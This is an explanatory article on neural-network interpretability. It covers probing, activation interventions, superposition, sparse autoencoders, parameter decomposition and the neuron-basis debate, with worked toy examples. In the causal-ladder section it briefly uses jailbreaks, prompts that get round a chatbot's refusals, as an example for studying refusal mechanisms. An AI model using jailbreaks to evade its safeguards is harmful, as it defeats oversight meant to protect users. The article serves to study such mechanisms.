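# Validity and durability of probing and causal intervention methods for interpreting neural networks

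## What probing and causal intervention measure

Probing and causal intervention are two ways of studying what happens inside a trained neural network. A network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at a missing word, through many arithmetic steps, and anyone with access to the network can record the intermediate numbers. In probing, researchers try to predict a property of the input from those numbers. In causal intervention, they change the numbers partway through the computation and observe what happens to the output. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how networks arrive at their outputs, have applied both methods to questions ranging from English grammar to why a chatbot refuses a request.

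Engineers choose how a network learns but not what it ends up computing, and the numbers recorded from it are not labeled with what they represent. Every finding therefore requires inferring something about the network from a measurement, and most disputes over these methods are about that inference.

### A small transformer

Most of the networks studied with these methods are transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. An invented transformer, far smaller than any in use, can serve as an example. Its task is to fill the gap in "The keys near the door ___ rusty" with "is" or "are". It starts by assigning a list of four numbers to each position in the sentence. The word "keys" gets (1, 0, 2, 0) and the gap gets (0, 0, 0, 1). The first number is 1 for every plural noun and −1 for every singular one, and the third is 2 for plurals and −2 for singulars.

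The lists then pass through layers, each with two parts. The first part, the attention heads, carries information between positions. For each position it updates, a head gives every position a weight, takes the weighted average of their lists, transforms it and adds the result to the list at the position being updated. In the example, one head in the first layer puts nearly all its weight on "keys" and adds (1, 0, 2, 0) to the gap. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and here it adds (0, 1, 0, 0). The gap now holds (1, 1, 2, 1). In the second layer the heads add nothing and the MLP adds (0, 0, 0, 1), whatever the sentence, which brings the total to (1, 1, 2, 2). The final step uses only the third entry, giving "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. Here the third entry is 2, so the network outputs "are".

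An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and position for a given input. The residual stream is the running total at each position, which every layer takes as its input and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a plain sum, which for two layers comes to

h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂

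where h₀ is the starting list and the other terms are what the heads and the MLP of each layer add. (They leave out a rescaling step that real transformers also contain.) The sum is convenient because a researcher can trace any part of the total back to the component that added it.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fills gaps in sentences in much the same way, but its standard version has 12 layers and 768 numbers at each position. In a network of that size, a property rarely has its own entry. Many researchers expect to find it along a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of entries, and many suspect that such directions overlap because the network stores more properties than it has entries. These two ideas, called the linear representation hypothesis and superposition, are still unproven.

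### Reading and overwriting

In probing, a researcher runs the network on many sentences, saves the activations, and labels each sentence with the property of interest. The researcher then trains a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the property can be read from the activations. In the toy network, a probe that used only the first entry in the list of activations at the gap would always predict correctly whether the subject is singular or plural, and so would a probe that used only the third.

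An experimenter overwrites an activation by running the network up to some layer, replacing all or part of the list with other values, and letting the remaining layers run. In the toy network, changing the third entry from 2 to −2 after the first layer changes the answer from "are" to "is". Changing the first entry from 1 to −1 instead leaves the answer as "are", even though both entries carried perfect information about the subject.

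Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a general version of the same situation, in which the activations split into two parts. One part holds the information, and the later layers use only the other part. They expect this to happen in practice because, when the lists of activations are long, even a simple probe is flexible enough to detect something that the rest of the network ignores.

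Probing and causal intervention agreed in one well-known case. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single number inside it that predicted whether a review was positive or negative as well as the best systems of the day. When they held that number at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. The number does not determine which character comes next, so the experiment shows control over one aspect of the output and leaves the rest of the computation unexplained.

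### Three claims about a plural subject

The claim that BERT "encodes" whether a sentence's subject is plural could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The claim that BERT represents grammatical number could mean that number can be decoded from its activations. This is well established. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, trained linear probes on BERT's activations for nouns and verbs, and at every layer the probes removed nearly all the uncertainty about number. This is not very surprising, since English plurals can usually be recognized from the form of the word. Li and colleagues propose that a network has learned to model a property only if an equally simple function of the raw input could not recover it. Lasri and colleagues cite a result that raises a stronger worry, which is that under a weak assumption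 BERT's activations contain as much information as the sentence itself. If so, the activations contain, in some form, everything that could be worked out from the sentence, and a probe mostly measures how easily that information can be extracted.

A use claim is a claim that the network's behaviour depends on particular information. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested such a claim on sentences like "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". They used probes to find eight directions that together separated singular from plural subjects. They then pushed BERT's activations along those directions to the opposite side and let the remaining layers run. When they did this at layer 8, at every position in the sentence, BERT went from choosing the right verb form 91.7% of the time to choosing the wrong one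 84.6% of the time. If the push had only destroyed the information, BERT would have been guessing, and about half its answers would have been right. To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen applied the same push to words that are neither nouns nor verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. A push along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8.

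However, these figures come from a setting that moves each coordinate to the far side at four times its original distance, rather than to its mirror image. BERT may never produce activations like that on its own. Gentler settings gave the same pattern with a smaller effect.

A network can also use an encoding to a greater or lesser degree. Earlier experiments of this kind had reported much weaker effects. In a 2021 experiment by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, the largest was no more than 35 percentage points. Hao and Linzen take such results to suggest that the directions then under study were a fairly small part of how the network represented the property. They also say that a null result from their method can never show that BERT does *not* use an encoding, because the probes might have missed it.

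In BERT's last layers, a noun's grammatical number seems to stay decodable well after it has stopped affecting the verb. Lasri and colleagues could still read number from nouns in layers 10 to 12, but pushing along directions found at the subject's position in those layers had no effect on the verb. Pushing along directions found at the verb's own position in layer 12 cut accuracy to 7.6%. The probing and intervention results come from different papers that used different sentences, so the comparison is loose.

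Finally, the report could be a representation claim, meaning a claim that the network encodes the property in a stated form. "BERT has a plural direction" is one such claim, and it appears to be wrong in detail, even though number is both decodable and used. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT uses separate sets of directions for nouns and verbs. The location of the number information also varies. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" repeats the subject's number. In such sentences, Hao and Linzen could change the activations at both "author" and "admires" without affecting the choice of "is", because the information had also spread to other positions. An accurate representation claim would have to specify the directions, the layer, the positions and the type of sentence.

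### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs. The first, association, concerns whether A goes together with B. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, concerns whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself settle a question on a higher one.

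Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to interpretability. Their running example is a chatbot refusing a harmful request. Here, h is an activation and y is whether the model refuses.

- **Association** compares p(y | h) with p(y): does knowing the activation help to predict refusal? If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not follow that the layer produces refusals, since something earlier in the network might influence both the activation and the refusal by separate routes.
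- **Intervention** concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), the chance of refusal when an experimenter sets the activation to a chosen value h̃. A change shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals.
- **Counterfactual** questions concern a single run. Given one prompt on which a jailbreak worked, what change to the activation would have made the model refuse?

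Decodability claims are therefore on the first rung, and most use claims are on the second. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary overwriting of an activation does not support claims on the third rung, because a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed while the activation changes. They imagine a network that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its layer-5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in".

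This restriction matters more for questions about a concept, such as "location" or "subject number", than for questions about a single activation vector. A neural network's computation is deterministic once any random draws are fixed, and every intermediate number is recorded, so the experimenter can rerun the prompt with one activation vector swapped. That seems to answer a question about the vector itself, and Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem when swapping activations coincides with a true counterfactual. But if the subject had been singular, much else in the activations would also have been different, and the rerun does not settle which of those differences should accompany the change in subject number.

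Representation claims do not fit neatly on any rung. Their main difficulty is identifiability, which means whether the available evidence could single out one explanation. Many different directions may allow equally accurate probes, and pushing activations along any of several directions may change the output. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a direction that matches human labels for honesty. If the honest texts in the data also happen to be the formal ones, the direction fits "formality" just as well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish the two. Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to identify. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and affects behaviour related to it. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace (a set of directions taken together) a feature, and treat its meaning as a separate question.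 So two people could accept every measurement of BERT above and still disagree about whether it has a plural feature.

Interpretability papers often make stronger claims than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and used a language model, under human oversight, to assign a rung to each method and to the wording of each claim. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the claims they could score, or 47% after they discounted habitual phrasing such as "the circuit". The gap was two rungs in 12.4%, typically where a paper reported a probing result with a verb like "encodes". These figures depend heavily on how the claims were coded. The scheme treats "encodes" as counterfactual language, but many researchers use it to mean only that the information can be decoded, and the seven models that repeated the exercise agreed only moderately.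 The study is therefore better evidence of how easily the wording could mislead readers than of how many findings are wrong.

### Validity and durability

A result is valid for a claim if it supports that claim, and durable if it would still support the claim after a change in the theory of how networks represent features. Under any theory of how networks work, probe accuracy is valid evidence that grammatical number can be decoded from BERT but poor evidence that BERT uses it.

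Getting similar results from repeated experiments does not guarantee that the method's assumptions are correct. Hao and Linzen repeated their experiment on 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points and got similar results, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one network. The results are much weaker evidence that the encoding is linear, because every run used the same procedure, which assumes linearity.

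Barez and colleagues describe how the explanation of networks that had learned group operations changed twice. These operations can be chained together, like successive shuffles of a pack of cards. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that rewrites such operations as matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In 2025 Wu and colleagues argued that both were incomplete and offered a framework that covers the two. The three explanations describe the algorithm differently, but an activation recorded in 2023 is the same list of numbers under all of them.

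A finding is more exposed to such revisions when its wording relies on more theory. No new theory of features could falsify the statement "Pushing activations along these eight directions at layer 8 makes BERT choose the wrong verb form", because it mentions only numbers and outputs. "Reversing BERT's encoding of subject number makes it choose the wrong verb form" assumes that the eight directions carry grammatical number and little else. If superposition is right, a push along one direction also disturbs any others that overlap with it. The check on other words provides some reassurance, but it cannot rule out that the push altered something else about the nouns and verbs themselves.

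The claim that BERT encodes grammatical number linearly is even more open to revision. Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction found by a probe may capture only part of a higher-dimensional structure, and that probes trained on different data may find different parts of it. If BERT turned out to encode number this way, researchers would have to redescribe the encoding, but they would have no reason to revise the count of wrong verbs.

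## How theories of feature representation have changed

Whether BERT has a plural feature depends on what counts as a feature, and researchers have changed their minds about that several times. Since the early 2010s they have looked for features in single neurons, then in overlapping directions, then in circles and other curved shapes, and some now look in a network's weights instead of its activations. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped move the field away from neurons argued that it should return to them.

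Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) tells most of this history using the ideas of Thomas Kuhn, a philosopher of science who thought that scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until unsolved problems pile up and cause a crisis. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside networks, took its paradigm from computational neuroscience, including the idea that networks "represent" things. He sees two "waves" within that paradigm, each with its own methods and standard for a worthwhile result. He grants that his account is subjective, and that someone who treats the field as part of machine learning could fairly say it has no paradigm yet.

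### Single neurons

An MLP expands the list of numbers at each position into a longer one, applies a simple function to each entry separately, and converts the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are its neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a reason to look for meaning in individual neurons. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, neurons are special in a way that arbitrary mixtures of them are not. Nothing similar singles out the entries of the lists that a language model starts from. Someone could mix those entries with an invertible transformation, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a network with identical outputs.

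During Sharkey's first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers collected the images that activated a neuron most and looked for what they had in common. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had studied cells in the visual system in much the same way in 1959. The deep learning researchers found neurons that responded to curves, dog heads and Donald Trump. They treated a feature as whatever property of the input a neuron responded to. Many people in deep learning doubted that networks contained any interpretable structure, so documenting some was a contribution.

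Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

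### Overlapping directions

Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if every feature has a fixed direction Wᵢ and the activation h is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

If the directions that represent features had to be at right angles, a layer could store only as many features as it has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features by using directions that are only roughly at right angles. This would explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, because there would be too few neurons to give each feature its own.

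For example, a network could store three features in two numbers by using the directions W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To read a feature back, it multiplies the activation by the feature's direction entry by entry, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. (This last step is a common choice of simple function in MLPs, called ReLU.)

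| Features present | Activation | Totals for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one of the three features is present, it is recovered perfectly. If two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out completely. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if the features rarely occur together. If each occurs independently in one input out of 20, two or more occur together in about 0.7% of inputs, compared with 50% if each occurs in half of inputs.

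Both entries of the activation are polysemantic here. The first, for example, is positive for feature 1 and negative for the other two. Intervening on one feature can also change the reading for another. If only feature 2 is present and an experimenter adds W₁, the activation becomes (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for feature 2 drops from 1 to 0.5.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on invented data to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each network compressed a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then rebuilt it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a matrix and b a list of constants, both learned in training. When five features had to fit into two numbers and each feature was present most of the time, the network stored the two most important features and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, it stored more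 of them in overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never did this. The experiment showed that superposition can happen, but they wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

If real networks do use superposition, researchers need some way of recovering the hidden directions. The sparse autoencoder, which became the main tool of Sharkey's second wave, is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training adjusts the dictionary to keep this quantity low:

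loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

The first term of the loss is the squared error between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, on the total size of the coefficients, and it favours reconstructions that use few directions. In practice, researchers then treated a feature as a direction in the dictionary and inferred its meaning from the texts that activated it most.

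The penalty on coefficients can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose features 1 and 2 in the table often occur together. Their own directions rebuild (0.5, 0.87) with two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with room for a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87) itself, rebuilds it with one coefficient of 1, for a penalty of λ. Training would then tend to add a "feature" that is only a combination of two others.

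Sharkey lists the problems that the second wave had not solved by mid-2025:

- Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues had considered three, and worked with the idea that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and there was no general way to find them or to say where one ends and the next begins.
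- Features have a geometry, with some close together and others in regular patterns, which the theory did not explain.
- Small dictionaries miss features, while the features in large ones are not basic units.
- A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. A specific feature can also "absorb" part of a general one, so that the general one stays silent on inputs where it should be active.
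- It was unclear what it means for a representation to spread over several layers or attention heads.
- Attempts to use sparse autoencoders for practical tasks had given mixed results.

In Sharkey's account, the final setback was a 2025 report by Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind on such practical tasks. He says the field has since entered a crisis, but that good work within the second wave was continuing.

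### Days, months and circles

In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. For example, a circle of days could put Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday a seventh of a turn further on at (0.62, 0.78), and so on around to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate alone cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, but the two together identify every day, and adding three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) cite the finding in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* as a case in which the model computes with a two-dimensional structure and no single direction is enough.

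Researchers later found other curved shapes. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, lists curves for years in history and for a character's position in a line of text, and surfaces for colours. Researchers have also begun to build probes and interventions that follow a curve instead of a straight line.

However, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (March 2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues showed that a circle of months can arise from ordinary linear features in superposition. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text. They trained an autoencoder, much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, to compress each list of 10,000 zeros and ones into 1,000 numbers. The autoencoder gave each word one direction, and the directions for the twelve months formed a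 circle. They found the same circle in the word lists themselves, without using a network, because January shares passages with December and February more often than with August.

The autoencoder kept this pattern because overlap between directions can be useful, whereas in the triangle example it only created noise. "Christmas" is more likely to appear in a passage that contains "December", so a direction for "December" that overlaps with the one for "Christmas" helps to rebuild both. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. A linear decoder could recover the months from their overlapping directions with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

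The autoencoder could barely rebuild "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but it did much better in real passages, where the band members' surnames also appeared, so a probe for "Beatles" might partly be detecting the surnames. Linear probes could also miss many words. In a version with 800 numbers, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words by the threshold that Prieto and colleagues chose, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

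Prieto and colleagues attribute some circles, but not all, to word statistics. Networks trained on clock arithmetic, such as 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock, also form circles, although every pair of numbers occurs together equally often in their data. These networks need the sine and cosine of an angle for their calculations. When the researchers kept only the directions carrying these quantities, removing over 90% of the dimensions, accuracy was still 94%. Removing only the sine and cosine directions reduced it to 3%.

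A circular representation is therefore poor evidence of how a network uses it. The March result does not refute the claim that language models calculate with circular representations of days and months, because that claim also rests on interventions, and an autoencoder that only reproduces its input does not need calendar arithmetic. Both explanations could be true of the same model if word statistics arranged the months in a circle and later layers used that arrangement.

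### Several linear representation hypotheses

Whether circles count against the linear representation hypothesis depends on which version is meant. Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. In the first version, going from singular to plural always adds the same vector. In the second, a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to read off a property. The third is the additive picture behind superposition, and the fourth allows a feature to occupy a plane or a larger subspace. The circle of days fits the fourth version but not the first, because going from Monday to Tuesday adds (−0.38, 0.78), while going from Thursday to Friday adds (0, −0.87).

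The versions also differ in how much of a network's computation they cover. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a strong form, in which linear features account for all of it, from weaker forms, in which they may account for only part. It also points out that people might not understand the features even if the strong form is true, since many might correspond to no human concept.

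Yao and colleagues give a more technical reason to distinguish the versions: a vector to read with and a vector to add are different kinds of object, even when they contain the same numbers. For example, an attention head computes how much weight one position gives another from the dot product of a query vector, computed at the first position, and a key vector, computed at the second. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key leaves these dot products unchanged, so the network gives exactly the same outputs.

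Suppose that, before this change, the average queries for plural and singular words differ by (1, 1), and a probe on the queries also has weights (1, 1). After the change, the averages differ by (2, 1), but the probe needs weights (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which measures how closely their directions match, falls from 1 to 0.8. Whether the probe has the same direction as the difference in averages therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the network down.

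This particular rescaling does not affect the residual stream, where most researchers compare directions, so it gives no reason to distrust angles measured there. But Yao and colleagues' broader point still applies: using a probe's weights as a vector to add assumes a way of measuring angles and lengths, an assumption that papers often do not mention.

### Mechanisms in the weights

The theories so far concern features in activations. Sharkey and his collaborators have proposed starting instead from the weights, the fixed numbers that a network learns in training. Their method, called parameter decomposition, is meant to split the weights into components that add up to the originals, so that each component does one job and most inputs need only a few components. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should not change the network's output on inputs that don't involve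 the sky.

A layer that doubles the first entry of a list and multiplies the second by five can be split in more than one way. One component could double the first entry while another multiplies the second by five, or two identical components could each produce half of each output. Both splits add up to the original layer, but for the input (1, 0), the first needs only one component and the second needs both. The first therefore fits Sharkey's criteria for parameter decomposition better. These are that the components must sum to the original weights, that as few as possible should be needed on any input, and that each should be as simple as possible.

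He calls the resulting components mechanisms and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates particular mechanisms. This would make computation more basic than representation. Days of the week would lie on a circle because some later mechanism processes them as points on a circle, and the boundaries of a multidimensional feature would be those of the mechanism that uses it. The months also lie on a circle in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, but that circle came from the data, which suggests that later mechanisms cannot be the whole explanation.

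Adam Shai, another researcher, objected in the comments that parameter decomposition looked like the second wave with parameters in place of activations. To make the point, he rewrote Sharkey's paragraphs as an announcement of "Activation Decomposition", in which features are also defined by mechanisms, changing little else. He added that researchers already tend to count something as a representation only if it matters to the computation, which is why they run interventions. Sharkey replied that he had not called the method a new wave, and that it resembles the second wave because he and his colleagues designed it to solve that wave's problems.

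Shai seems right that the change in concepts is smaller than it first appears, but the methods still differ technically. A sparse autoencoder can keep adding directions, and its reconstruction has some error. In parameter decomposition, the components must add up to the network's original weights, so they leave nothing out and there is a limit to how finely they can split. Sharkey wrote in 2025 that parameter decomposition methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show these advantages in practice. In an interview summarized in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicted that no single tool will be best for everything and that parameter decomposition will be the tool for attention.

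### Cammarata's case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata questions the move away from neurons. He argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, though he presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Cammarata had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and had helped propose superposition as the explanation.

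Cammarata looked again at the images that activate the neuron and noticed that cat faces and car fronts share a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and round shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. These additional cases are better evidence than the original two, since almost any two pictures have something in common. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

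He explains most of the remaining apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, the meanings that share a neuron are related, so their grouping is informative, whereas under superposition they share it because they rarely occur together, and knowing one tells a researcher almost nothing about the others.

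Cammarata and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He later added standard improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or training data. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. If the original neurons had mixed features because there were too few neurons, the mixing should have remained. However, the result depends on his judgment of what is easy to interpret, and interpretable neurons in the improved network do not establish how the original worked.

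The evidence from language models is more preliminary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and the audit counted these two poles separately. It estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, after a recount of GPT-2 XL, Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

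Mowshowitz warns that the earlier figure of 1.7% interpretable neurons and the later figure of 90% are not comparable. They come from different models, and even within GPT-2 XL, the 2023 test counted a neuron as interpretable only if a short explanation predicted more than half of the variation in its activation, whereas the recount included any neuron with one main meaning. The recount's sample of 500 puts its figure within about four percentage points, so the uncertainty is mostly about what should count as interpretable.

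Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, mainly objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning because a chain of associations connects them, it is hard to say what would count as two. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers could understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understood all of it.

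*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tries to make the claim more testable. It groups the small circuits involving a neuron into "modes" and compares neurons with random directions. It also tests written descriptions of neurons by using them to predict when the neurons fire. This is a better test than a judgment about relatedness, because a description that is too loose should predict badly. The paper concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

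The other follow-up examines neurons' outputs rather than the inputs that activate them. Each neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For instance, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that selected neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

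Even if Cammarata is entirely right about neurons, there could still be superposition in the residual stream, where researchers most often train probes. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as having more features than dimensions. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, and all of them write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. If most of those neurons have a meaning of their own, their output directions must overlap, and the residual stream would fit that definition.

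### What each theory makes of a probe's direction

A linear probe for grammatical number in BERT's residual stream has 768 weights. In the first wave, a researcher would naturally have looked next for a neuron that responds to plurals. A researcher who found none might have concluded that the probe had combined several neurons that actually represented other things.

Under superposition, a probe's weights approximate a real feature direction, but nearby features distort the estimate and interfere with the probe's output. If those features represent words or properties that tend to accompany plurals, the interference may make a probe for plurals more accurate, which makes its accuracy a worse guide to what the direction represents.

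If the property lies on a curve, the probe has found only one of the axes needed to describe it. This may not matter for grammatical number, which has only two values in English, but it matters a great deal for days of the week, which lie on a circle. Pushing the representation of Monday along one axis would move it towards the middle of the circle, where no day is represented.

The direction might not be a feature by Sharkey's definition. In the toy transformer of the previous section, a probe could read the subject's number from the first entry, but no mechanism responds to it, so that entry would not be a feature. A researcher would have to find the part of the weights that uses a direction before calling it a feature.

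On Cammarata's view, the direction is a summary of what many neurons have written. Because the residual stream is a sum, the probe's reading splits exactly into contributions, again leaving out the rescaling step:

w · h = w · (starting list + attention outputs + MLP constants) + a₁(w · v₁) + a₂(w · v₂) + …

Here w is the list of probe weights, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the layers up to that point, and vᵢ is the vector that the neuron adds. A researcher could rank the neurons by their contributions and see what each one responds to. Cammarata expects this to matter most for broad concepts. He thinks that "deception" is a useful starting point but that a single direction would probably hide finer distinctions among the neurons behind deceptive behaviour.

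## Training a probe to read information from activations

Researchers still train probes in much the same way as they always have, though theories of what a probe's direction means have changed several times. Barez and colleagues place the method's most productive years between 2016 and 2019, when researchers extracted many properties from networks' layers, such as parts of speech, semantic roles and sentence length. Most of the checks that probing papers use today came out of later debates over what those results showed.

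### From labeled sentences to a score

To train a probe for grammatical number, a researcher labels each sentence 1 if its subject is plural and 0 if singular, saves the network's activations for each sentence, and trains a classifier on part of the data to predict the labels from the activations. The network's weights stay fixed. Papers usually report the classifier's accuracy on the held-out data.

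The most common classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here p is the probability that the subject is plural. For a sentence with label y, the loss is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is close to zero when the probe puts a high probability on the correct label, and large when it is confidently wrong. Training adjusts w and b to lower the average loss.

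Suppose that activations have only two entries and that there are four training sentences:

| Subject | Activation | p before training | p after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural | (2, 1) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| plural | (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| singular | (−1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| singular | (−2, −1) | 0.50 | 0.18 |

All weights start at zero, so the probe gives every sentence a probability of 0.5, and the average loss is 0.69. The slope of the average loss for each weight is the mean of (p − y) times the matching entry of the activation. This slope is −0.75 for the first weight and 0 for the second, and the slope for b is also 0. A step of size 1 against the slope gives w = (0.75, 0) and reduces the loss to 0.29. The probe now classifies all four training sentences correctly. But it gives a new singular sentence with the activation (0.4, 1) a 0.57 probability of being plural, so it wrongly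 classifies it as plural. If it classifies three other new sentences correctly, its held-out accuracy is 75%.

Because a straight line separates these training sentences perfectly, ever larger weights would keep lowering the loss, so researchers usually add a penalty λ‖w‖². Real activations make overfitting much easier. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, which would fit its training data perfectly even if the activations contained no information about the labels. Each example was a prompt about conflicting values. The probe used the activation just before the model's answer to predict whether judges would label that answer a "derail". The study trained the probe on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set. It also reran the whole procedure 200 times per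 layer with shuffled labels to measure how well it scores when the labels are meaningless.

These checks guard against luck, but they don't detect a probe that is reliably accurate for the wrong reason. This can happen if the probe is powerful enough to compute the answer itself, if the information was already easy to read from the input, or if the label is correlated with something else in the data.

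### Control tasks

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the entries in an activation vector. Many researchers have instead used small MLPs, which can combine the entries in more complicated ways and so learn more of the task themselves. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They tested it on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that tagged each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

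For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its activation and memorizing that word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

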